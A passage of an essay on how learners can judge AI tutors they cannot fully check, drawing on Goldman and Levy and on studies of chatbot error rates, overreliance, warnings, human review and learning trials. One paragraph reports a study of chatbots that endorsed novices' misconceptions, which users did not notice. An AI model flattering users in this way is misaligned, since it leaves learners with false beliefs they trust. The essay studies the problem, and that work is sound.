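Goldman thinks a novice who can't follow a debate between two experts can still reasonably, though not conclusively, infer that one knows more if that expert has an apparent reply to every objection and the other has none. He gives less weight to quick, smooth delivery, which a well-coached witness can also manage. Both signs lose most of their value with a language model, which can produce an apparent reply to any objection in seconds, including an objection to something true. A person usually has to study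 for years before she can talk fluently and in detail about membranes, so her fluency is evidence of study. A chatbot is just as fluent when it is wrong, as some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students had noticed.

Agreement among experts is better evidence, but only if they are partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so even a thousand of them add no evidence that he is right. In general, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first expert is wrong. Likewise, if five classmates all got their explanation from the same chatbot, their agreement adds no evidence that the chatbot is right.

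A different chatbot is a better check than a disciple. Suppose it would confirm 90% of the first chatbot's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Its agreement would then triple the odds that an answer is right. If the first chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, about seven in every 1,000 answers that both give will be wrong. But the second chatbot might be as likely to confirm the diffusion story as the correct explanation, and its agreement would then be no evidence for either.

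Credentials are a reason to trust a tutor because people who know the field have tested the person who holds them. Language models have exam scores, but these are a poorer guide to how well a model knows any one topic, because models' strengths differ from people's. A person who passes graduate physics exams seldom fails on the basics, but GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer 100 times out of 100 to two questions from a test of elementary mechanics, though it may have misread the pictures.

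A teacher's recommendation is a credential too. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots that higher-education teachers had set up by writing instructions for existing models. The teachers tried out their chatbots, but half of these conversations lasted no more than about 1.3 minutes. A lecturer has presumably read every sentence of a chapter she wrote, but she can't read all her chatbot's answers before students do.

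Experts' interests can distort their conclusions even when they are sincere. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot has no financial interest of its own, but developers tune models partly on people's approval, which can favour agreeing with users over correcting them.

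*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025) describes a study in which novices solved problems with chatbots that either endorsed their misconceptions or corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, 47% of interactions involved unhelpful overreliance, compared with 3% for the one that corrected people. Users rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% didn't notice the flattery. Goldman considers an expert's interests one of the easier things for a novice to discover, but these users would have had to know they were wrong to discover the chatbot's bias.

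Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can't yet check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. If her predictions keep coming true, people can infer that she knows something they don't, without having to learn it themselves. A student can test a chatbot in the same way by giving it 50 textbook exercises and using the answer key to count its mistakes.

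A perfect score on 50 exercises suggests only that a chatbot's error rate is below about 6%, since a chatbot that is wrong 6% of the time still has nearly a 5% chance of getting them all right. The score also measures only the chatbot's answers, not the reasons it gives, and the developer may replace the model before the learner's exam.

Most students rely on their memory of how accurate the chatbot has been, which leaves out every mistake they missed. Suppose a chatbot has given a student 200 answers, 20 of them wrong, and she noticed 15% of the mistakes, or three. She may put the error rate at 1.5% when it is 10%.

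### Whether judging experts takes expertise

Levy agrees that Goldman's criteria identify real signs of reliability, but he argues that novices can't use them well when they most need to, because applying them takes expertise they lack. To decide whether a consensus is independent enough, for example, they have to know how much scientists in that field should rely on one another, which varies between fields and even within them. Credentials don't settle lasting disputes either, because both sides usually have them. For example, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences allied with people who cast doubt on climate science.

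Track records raise a similar problem. If a chatbot gets a student's exercises right, she has good evidence that it can do the exercises, but weaker evidence that the reasons it gives her are right. In the same way, a driver whose new brake pads work well has evidence that his mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

Levy compares novices who weigh up experts to *epistemic trespassers*, experts who pass judgement on questions outside their own field. If a virologist is unreliable about the economic costs of a lockdown, a layperson who judges between economists is unlikely to do better. Levy thinks people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. For example, someone who trusts a university will trust the people it gives degrees to. If she trusts the wrong institutions, checking credentials will lead her to the wrong experts, however carefully she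 does it.

One of Levy's examples suggests the problem may be worse with chatbots. To illustrate how a novice might observe success in a field she doesn't understand, he says he can easily tell whether ChatGPT is working as designed, because when it breaks down it produces obvious nonsense or nothing. That is true, but a chatbot that explains osmosis by the diffusion story would also pass this test.

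Levy's objection is strongest for long-running public disputes, in which dishonest people imitate the signs of expertise. Most of what a first-year student asks about is not disputed in this way, and someone has already published the answers to her exercises. She can also reasonably trust a tutor to the extent that its test results justify, provided that her university has tested it on her course and reported the results, and that she is right to trust the university.

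Levy instead proposes changing the environment so that the signs people use to judge reliability are more accurate. He compares this to the development of trade associations and stock exchanges once buyers and sellers could no longer rely on personal reputation. He admits that this would be difficult and could give governments or companies too much power.

### Following advice that is usually right

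A learner who can't tell when her AI tutor is wrong might do best to follow it every time. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, studied something close to this choice. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective. Effective praise might, for example, credit the pupil's effort instead of just saying "good job". After some training in this, the participants made some judgements alone and others with advice from GPT-4, which the researchers arranged to be right 80% of the time.

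The table averages over the four ways in which Chen and colleagues presented the advice.

| Group | Right overall | Wrong where GPT-4 was right | Wrong where GPT-4 was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tutors alone | 69.6% | 25.1% | 51.6% |
| Tutors with advice | 71.6% | 18.1% | 69.6% |
| Non-tutors alone | 71.4% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Non-tutors with advice | 75.5% | 10.8% | 79.6% |

The non-tutors followed the advice more often. In every 100 judgements, good advice prevented about nine mistakes and bad advice caused about five, for a net gain of four. The tutors rejected more good advice and gained only two. Copying GPT-4 every time would have scored 80%, better than either group, even though it would have repeated all of GPT-4's mistakes. A learner can therefore have a high rate of overreliance and still be following a sensible policy, if the source is usually right.

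Chen and colleagues report lower overreliance (74.4% for non-tutors and 66.0% for tutors) because their averages include the judgements people made without advice. For the same reason, they report higher error rates where GPT-4 was right (13.1% for non-tutors and 19.5% for tutors).

The policy helps only if the source is accurate enough. At the rates in the table, the non-tutors would have done worse with advice than without it if GPT-4 had been right less than about 69% of the time. They could not have known that its accuracy was 80%, and the researchers made sure that its first five pieces of advice in each condition were right. When the advice came with written reasons, people followed it more often whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect if fluent argument persuades people without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

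The experiment is weaker evidence that experts should defer. The tutors did no better than the others when working alone, so they had little expertise on this task to weigh against the advice. The difference between the two groups' gains could also easily be chance (p = 0.34). And misjudging one piece of praise doesn't affect the next judgement, whereas a student who accepts a wrong account of force will use it in later chapters.

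Students can also get answers wrong by trusting too little. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT on quiz questions. In 46 of them, the student ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly. In another 66, the student followed correct guidance and still answered wrongly, so trusting correct guidance didn't guarantee that a student could use it.

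### How often tutors are wrong

Whether a chatbot is good enough to follow depends on its error rate, and published rates vary widely. The table puts the rates for LearnLM's maths messages and GPT-4's statistics feedback beside three others. Liu and colleagues used a language model, calibrated against human judgements, to code 900 conversations between teachers' chatbots and their intended users. The model flagged incorrect content in 10.1% of them. In *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), six physics graduate students read 822 short exchanges between students and an AI "peer" and found a definitely incorrect statement in nearly 20%. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a test of five general chatbots, in which the researchers designed some questions to trip them up.

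| Study | Subject | What the researchers counted | Share with an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | School maths | Single messages | 0.1% |
| Herklotz and colleagues | University statistics | Pieces of feedback | 7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Mixed university subjects | Whole conversations | 10.1% |
| *From Intuition to Understanding* | Physics | Exchanges of about three turns | Nearly 20% |
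| CIDRAP | Medicine | Answers, some to adversarial questions | About 50% rated poor |

Part of the variation comes from what the researchers counted. Conversations in *EduWild* had a median of seven messages, or three or four chatbot replies. If each reply was equally likely to contain an error, a rate of 10.1% per conversation would mean roughly 3% per reply. The same calculation brings the physics figure down to about 7% per reply.

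LearnLM's task was also unusually easy. The researchers gave it the full question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. But good information alone doesn't explain the low error rate, since GPT-4 had the lecturers' solutions and still made many more errors. After the trial, the tutors reviewed only the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten, so a mistake in a draft they had approved unchanged would not have counted.

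Accuracy also depends on the model. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) compared tutors' replies to pupils' maths mistakes. SocraticLM, an open model built for teaching, was factually correct in about half of its replies. GPT-5 did far better, but it was also the judge. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) found that small models struggled with university multiple-choice questions, while GPT-based models were more accurate but still made errors.

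The same model can be much better at one subject than at a related one. KQED, a US public broadcaster, reported on a 2024 study by Pardos and Bhandari, who reduced ChatGPT's errors by having it answer each question repeatedly. The error rate fell from 47% to 2% in intermediate algebra, but only from 29% to 13% in statistics. Today's models would do better on both, but a student who has learned to trust a chatbot in algebra still can't assume it is as good at statistics. The chatbot described in University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class* kept giving law students inaccurate or misleading feedback.

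A chatbot can also be reliable at one part of a tutor's job and poor at another. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested models that diagnose pupils' misconceptions. Fine-tuned models were almost perfect at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they tended to classify the reasoning behind a right answer as right too. Most of the faulty reasoning they missed came from two questions in which a common mistake happens to produce the correct number. A pupil who asks "Is this right?" about such a question may be wrongly reassured about her method because her answer is correct.

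Few comparable counts of mistakes exist for human tutors. Herklotz and colleagues chose not to compare GPT-4 with people, because the realistic alternative in a course of about 300 students was no individual feedback. They cite some studies in which a model's feedback was more correct than a person's and others in which it was no better. The LearnLM trial compared how well pupils did afterwards, not how many mistakes their tutors made. Chen and colleagues' study allows a direct comparison on one narrow task, judging praise. GPT-4 matched the experts' verdicts 88% of the time before the researchers fixed its accuracy at 80%, while trained tutors working alone matched them about 70% of the time.

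According to *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025), human teaching staff make errors too, but they can go back over what they said or ask the course instructor, which the course's AI assistant could not do.

Textbooks contain notorious errors, such as the diffusion story, but there is no textbook error rate to compare with these figures. A textbook's mistakes are the same in every copy, so one teacher who notices them can warn a whole class, whereas a chatbot may make a mistake in a single conversation that no teacher ever reads. Still, even a public mistake can go uncorrected for a long time, as the diffusion story shows.

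### The errors that trust lets through

If a tutor is wrong in 2% of its answers, a student who asks it 200 questions in a term will get about four wrong answers. If she notices 15% of them, the rate at which statistics learners reported errors in Li and colleagues' study, she will miss about 3.4.

Now suppose she judges every answer as the engineering students judged GPT-5.1's solutions, rejecting 92% of wrong ones and 21% of right ones. On average, she will reject 3.7 of the four wrong answers and about 41 of the 196 right ones, so about 8% of her rejections will be correct. The table shows both calculations for other error rates.

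| Tutor's error rate | Wrong answers in 200 | Unnoticed at 15% detection | Share of the stricter student's rejections that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.4% |
| 2% | 4 | 3.4 | 8% |
| 7% | 14 | 11.9 | 25% |
| 20% | 40 | 34 | 52% |

These are illustrations, not predictions, because the detection rates come from different people doing different tasks. At a 2% error rate, the stricter student would usually be wrong if she believed the opposite of an answer she rejected. If rejecting an answer only means looking it up, she makes about 45 searches to catch nearly four errors. That may be worth the time before a pharmacology exam but not before a pub quiz.

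Herklotz and colleagues expect students to spot other errors in GPT-4's feedback besides the currency mistake. These include vocabulary slips, such as *Datenset* for the German *Datensatz* (dataset), mentions of birds and fish in feedback on a table of cat and dog owners, and cases in which the model ignored information in the task. In 34 pieces of feedback on one question about quartiles, it used the table from an earlier question instead of the new one. A student who had read the right table could see that the numbers didn't match.

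The convincing conceptual errors are harder to notice because nothing on the page contradicts them. One exam question used a variable coded 1 if a household had any children and 0 if it had none. In 30 pieces of feedback, GPT-4 treated this variable as the number of children. A student who believed this would read the result as the effect of each additional child, which sounds sensible. In six other cases, the model failed to explain that Spearman's correlation suits ordinal variables.

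Some errors fall in between. In 14 cases, GPT-4 showed students one valid formula for the chi-squared statistic, which measures how strongly two categories are related, but explained the steps of another. A careful reader could notice that the explanation didn't match the formula, but a beginner might well think she had misunderstood.

Of the 70 students who took the exam, 34, or nearly half, got wrong feedback on the question about quartiles. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of those who answered called the feedback useful. They were probably right about the feedback as a whole, but that overall judgment couldn't help them identify which question's feedback to doubt.

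## Designing and using tutors that learners cannot fully check

The Munich lecturers were much better placed than their students to find the faulty feedback on quartiles because they knew which table the question used. A lecturer who noticed the mistake once could have corrected it for all 34 students. If the lecturers had read five randomly chosen pieces of feedback on each of the 38 tasks, or 190 of the 2,389, they would have had about a 97% chance of seeing at least one of the faulty ones on quartiles.

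When a teacher or a tutor's designer checks the answers, fewer wrong ones reach students, because the checker knows the subject. One check can also protect many students. But someone has to take the time to do it, and the learner has to trust that it was done well. Rarer mistakes can still be missed. Checking five texts per task would have had only about a 37% chance of finding a mistake that affected six out of 70 students.

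### Making a chatbot easier to doubt

The easiest changes to make leave the checking to the learner but are meant to help her do it better. In their 2026 follow-up to the statistics course with planted errors, Li and colleagues tried both shorter answers and a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty.

Learners with the shorter answers were better at detecting errors that contained a logical fallacy. This makes sense, because conflicting statements are easier to compare when they are close together. But the shorter answers did not lead learners to use other resources more, so brevity probably helps only with mistakes that a learner can find in the text itself. A shorter version of the mistaken explanation of p-values, for example, would have been just as convincing.

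The chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers, but its effects on their learning were mixed. One likely reason is that learners can't tell which answers to doubt when every answer is hedged. If constant hedging makes a learner reject half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, she will believe fewer false answers, but the answers she accepts will be no more reliable than before. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make expressions of uncertainty more credible and to keep people learning when they use the chatbot less. Hedges would be more credible if they appeared mainly on answers likely to be wrong.

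Many chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested such a warning on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo (*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*). The pupils practised solving pairs of linear equations with a tutoring program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. Up to 12 pupils in each of seven classes saw a message that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other pupils saw a message telling them only to read his hints carefully.

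Pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others (p = 0.02). The two groups did not differ clearly in how many errors they made or how long they took. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so Nagashima and colleagues report no results for learning.

After the warning, pupils asked for 45% more hints, but it's hard to call this checking because the hints came from Maddox, the same fox they had been warned about. They may have wanted Maddox to clarify something they distrusted, or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. Maddox's hints were also fixed in advance and contained no errors, so the experiment couldn't show whether warned pupils are more likely to catch one. If a tutor does make mistakes, pupils who respond to a warning by asking for more hints may see more mistakes.

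A course could warn students about AI mistakes and also give them practice at finding them. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tutor. In one of its modes, the student gives instructions and the system deliberately writes code with subtle mistakes for her to find. Because the mistakes are deliberate, a course can tell her afterwards which ones she missed, which it can't do for a hallucination that nobody noticed. The practice would still have to carry over to ordinary chats, where mistakes are rarer and she isn't looking for them.

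### Starting from an answer that someone has checked

A designer can also try to reduce the number of wrong answers that reach the learner, most simply by having a person check hints that a model has written in advance. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, the Pardos and Bhandari study that KQED reported on, 274 people worked on problems in four areas of maths. Those given ChatGPT's hints gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. ChatGPT's hints also did slightly better than hints by human tutors, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

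In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) point out that a person had to check and agree to each of ChatGPT's suggestions. The gains are therefore evidence for hints that a person has checked, not for what ChatGPT would have told students directly. Each hint needs checking only once, even in a course with 300 students, so the check takes little work per student.

Nobody can check a conversation in advance, so designers of conversational tutors often put a correct solution in the prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives before the student writes anything. The model then doesn't have to solve the problem, but it can still misuse the solution, as GPT-4 sometimes did in Munich. The solution may also be mistaken. If a biology teacher pastes in a textbook passage that wrongly explains osmosis as diffusion, the tutor may teach that error more consistently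 than it would have without the passage.

The method also covers only the problems that someone has prepared. For the trial in Turkey described below, teachers prepared solutions and lists of common mistakes for 57 practice problems, which covered about 15% of one semester's maths in three grades. At that rate, covering the whole semester would take about 380 problems. A student who goes beyond the prepared problem and asks why a formula works gets an answer that nobody has checked.

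### Harm from wrong answers and harm from ready-made ones

A tutor can harm a student by telling her something false or by telling her something true that she needed to work out for herself. Checked solutions help only with the first problem. The best-known trial of AI tutors gives some idea of how much each problem matters.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, randomly assigning whole classes to one of three ways of practising maths. Some classes used only their books. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, whose prompt contained the teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without notes or a computer.

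For each tutor, the table shows the average score of the students who had only books plus the tutor's estimated effect. The figures come from an earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base lowered exam scores by 5.4 percentage points, or about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on the exam. Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

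Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the solutions and withheld answers, so comparing the two can't show which difference prevented the harm. To find out, Bastani and colleagues sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each practice problem. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. They then estimated how its error rate on each problem affected students' scores on that problem and on the matching exam question.

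Students' scores closely followed GPT Base's accuracy, so many had evidently accepted its errors. Compared with students who had books, those with GPT Base scored an estimated 36 points higher on a problem it always got right and about nine points lower on one where its reasoning was always wrong.

The errors mattered less in the exam. The estimates imply that GPT Base's users would have scored 3.5 points lower on the exam even if it had always been right during practice, and that its actual errors account for about two more points. On these figures, nearly two thirds of the harm came from something other than false answers. But none of the estimates behind this split is clearly different from zero, so the true shares could be quite different. Bastani and colleagues also examined how students used the tool, and conclude that most of the harm came from using it as a "crutch".

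If they are right, more accurate models won't solve the problem. Current models make far fewer mistakes in high-school maths than GPT-4 did, but a correct answer is at least as tempting to copy as a wrong one. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning between studies that used different model versions, although ChatGPT-4 does better on reasoning tests than ChatGPT-3.5. This fits the argument, but a meta-analysis can miss a real difference if it includes too few studies of each version.

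The trial also provides little evidence about false explanations, because the exam tested whether students could solve problems like those they had practised. A student who learned the right method but a wrong explanation of why it works could have got full marks.

### Making the student answer first

A tutor can make copying harder by waiting until the student has tried the problem. It can then compare her answer with a stored one, as the flashcard app did.

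*Turning Errors into Successes* tested this approach on 400 adults who had failed to write an equation for a simple fencing problem. They tried three more problems and got feedback after each. One was about a rectangular yard enclosed by 500 feet of fencing, with a ten-foot gate in a side of length x. A quarter of the participants saw only the correct equation. Some also got a general explanation, and others got that plus a personalized explanation of what they had done wrong. The rest discussed their attempt with a tutor built on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had the correct equation and a prepared explanation. The tutor asked questions and gave the answer only if the participant had not found it after six replies.

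One participant wrote x + 2y = 500 for the yard. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and then whether the gate took up the whole side. After another wrong attempt, the participant arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

People who had the tutor scored nine percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher on harder versions of the problems they had practised than people who read explanations. The researchers had predicted no benefit, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The tutor gave no detectable advantage on a problem with a missing side or on one that combined several features. Participants took the test immediately, so the results don't show how much they would remember later.

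Tutoring also took 13.3 minutes, compared with about seven for the explanations. The experiment doesn't show whether the others would have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes practicing more. Still, people who had the tutor found that the session was less frustrating and took less effort, and the difference in effort was greatest for those who knew least at the start.

Oreopoulos and colleagues tried to give pupils a reason to learn from an AI tutor instead of just getting answers from it. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee used a maths practice program called NUMI, with or without a tutor that avoided giving direct answers. Some pupils also had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, so a pupil who managed to copy one answer would still have to solve the next.

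The three-in-a-row rule made pupils practise more and raised the share who got three consecutive right answers by 28.7 percentage points, but by itself it led to no clear gain on a test a week later. The AI tutor slowed pupils down but made them more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. Among pupils who had to follow the rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three points higher on a question about what they had practised first. That gain was only marginally significant, and they did essentially no better on the matching question about material they hadn't practised.

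### A tutor that pupils rarely ask

Students may stop using a tutor that withholds answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Pupils in randomly chosen grades spent their daily remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available to coach them. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software.

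Grades offered Khanmigo improved by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year than grades that were not. Human tutoring typically achieves around 0.3, but it often costs several thousand dollars per pupil per year, compared with about $15 for this program. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises a gain of 0.14. That figure is fair to report, but it estimates the effect on a pupil who took part for the whole second year, not the effect of offering the program to a grade.

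Khanmigo may have contributed little even to the smaller gain. Other research found similar gains from practising on Khan Academy without AI, and the pupils in this trial seldom asked for help. Although 96% of them messaged Khanmigo at least once, in the second year the typical pupil did so in only 17% of exercise sessions with a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. One pupil who had already got a question wrong wanted the answer because they saw no point in doing it again.

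In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open automatically, which had no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote to it. The tutor in *Turning Errors into Successes* went further by putting participants into a conversation after each attempt. But the participants were paid adults in a session of about 20 minutes, so it is uncertain whether children would tolerate this every day for a year.

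### Having a teacher read the messages

The strictest safeguard is for a person to read each message before the student does. Oreopoulos and Low report that pupils in the UK trial of LearnLM did at least as well with drafts that a tutor had reviewed as with human tutors alone. On questions about a new topic, pupils who received the reviewed drafts were right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils whose tutor wrote the messages unaided.

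A tutor who knows the subject can also fix errors a novice would miss, as the biology teacher did with GPT-4o's analogies. But tutors in the LearnLM trial sent about three quarters of the drafts unchanged and very rarely found a factual error, and someone who reads hundreds of correct messages between errors may start to skim. A reviewer who believes a mistaken explanation, such as the diffusion story, will also approve it.

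Another option is for a person to tutor while the AI advises. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors during a lesson. Pupils' mastery of topics rose by four percentage points, and pupils of the least experienced tutors gained most. Those tutors may also be least able to recognise a bad suggestion. GPT-4's wrong advice about praise often misled even trained tutors.

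Both arrangements need a person for the whole lesson, which loses much of the saving from using a chatbot. A lecturer with 300 students could instead read a sample of conversations each week, starting with the questions students ask most, and correct any wrong answers. The first students to receive a wrong answer would have to wait for the correction, but it could still reach them before the exam.

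### Whether to teach the basics first

A course can also reduce the risk by choosing when students start using a chatbot. In Stevens News, Tiffany Li suggests that students wait to use one until they know the basics of a concept and are preparing for a test. Her experiment gives some support for this, because learners with less prior knowledge were harmed more by the chatbot's errors. But it compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not test introducing the chatbot earlier or later in the same course.

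Knowing the basics should help a student notice a false answer, but it may not stop her from copying a correct one. In the Turkish trial, students with GPT Base did worse on the exam even though a teacher had already taught the topic and reviewed it at the start of the session. A lecturer who delays the chatbot until revision week therefore also needs to make students attempt each problem before they ask about it.

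Beginners do not always have to wait before using an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Kestin and colleagues at Harvard, in which physics students learned one lesson from an AI tutor designed for the course and another in a well-taught class. They learned about twice as much from the AI tutor, as measured by a test straight afterwards. The participants in *Turning Errors into Successes* also began without the skill they were learning, and the researchers found no sign that those who knew least learned less from tutoring. These tutors worked on prepared material, so Li's advice makes more sense for a general chatbot that answers whatever a beginner asks.

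The strongest objection to the advice is that some people have nobody to teach them the basics. A student whose school has no physics teacher can't wait until she has learned some physics. If she refuses an explanation that is probably right, she may get no explanation at all, so she loses more than a student who can ask a lecturer the next morning.

There is some evidence that AI tutors help where teaching is scarce. In a trial in 11 Ghanaian schools, which Oreopoulos and Low also describe, two sessions a week with a maths tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations. *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (2026) found that pupils valued the chatbot's patience, spoke at greater length and asked more questions unprompted. But when they struggled early without support, they more often became frustrated than learned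 from it.

These pupils were all at school, as were the 1,763 pupils in the Sierra Leone trial described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). A learner who is not in school has nobody to step in when she gets stuck or to tell her that the tutor is wrong, so classroom results may overstate how well a tutor would work for her.

Someone in that position may not need a whole course to learn "the basics". A few pages of worked examples and some exercises with an answer key would give her something to compare the chatbot with. She could then ask for an explanation straight away and test it on the exercises before relying on it. A charity or education ministry that wants to help her would do more good by checking lessons for the chatbot to work from than by telling her to come back when she knows more.

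### Who bears more of the risk

Safeguards that depend on the learner tend to help people who already know how to use them. In the statistics course, people who had used chatbots less reported fewer errors. Jin (2024), in *Chatting with a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, found a related pattern among 81 people who used chatbots to interpret charts about learning. Both an ordinary chatbot and one that guided them through the charts improved their understanding. People who knew more about generative AI gained most, but this knowledge mattered less with the guided chatbot.

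Stronger students may also check more. *Coordination Regimes in Student–GenAI Interaction* found that high achievers tended to hand a task to the AI and verify the result, while low achievers tended to hand it over and withdraw. The two groups differed most in how often they ran the work and told the AI what happened. Some differences remained after the researchers accounted for earlier grades, which suggests that checking is partly a habit a course could teach.

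The students who would have to do the most checking are the least likely to act on a warning or a list of sources. A tutor that requires an attempt and compares it with a stored answer does some of the checking for everyone, but it doesn't necessarily close the gap between weaker and stronger students. In the Turkish trial, both AI tutors made practice scores more equal but had no significant effect on the inequality in exam scores. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that the weakest students were catching up.
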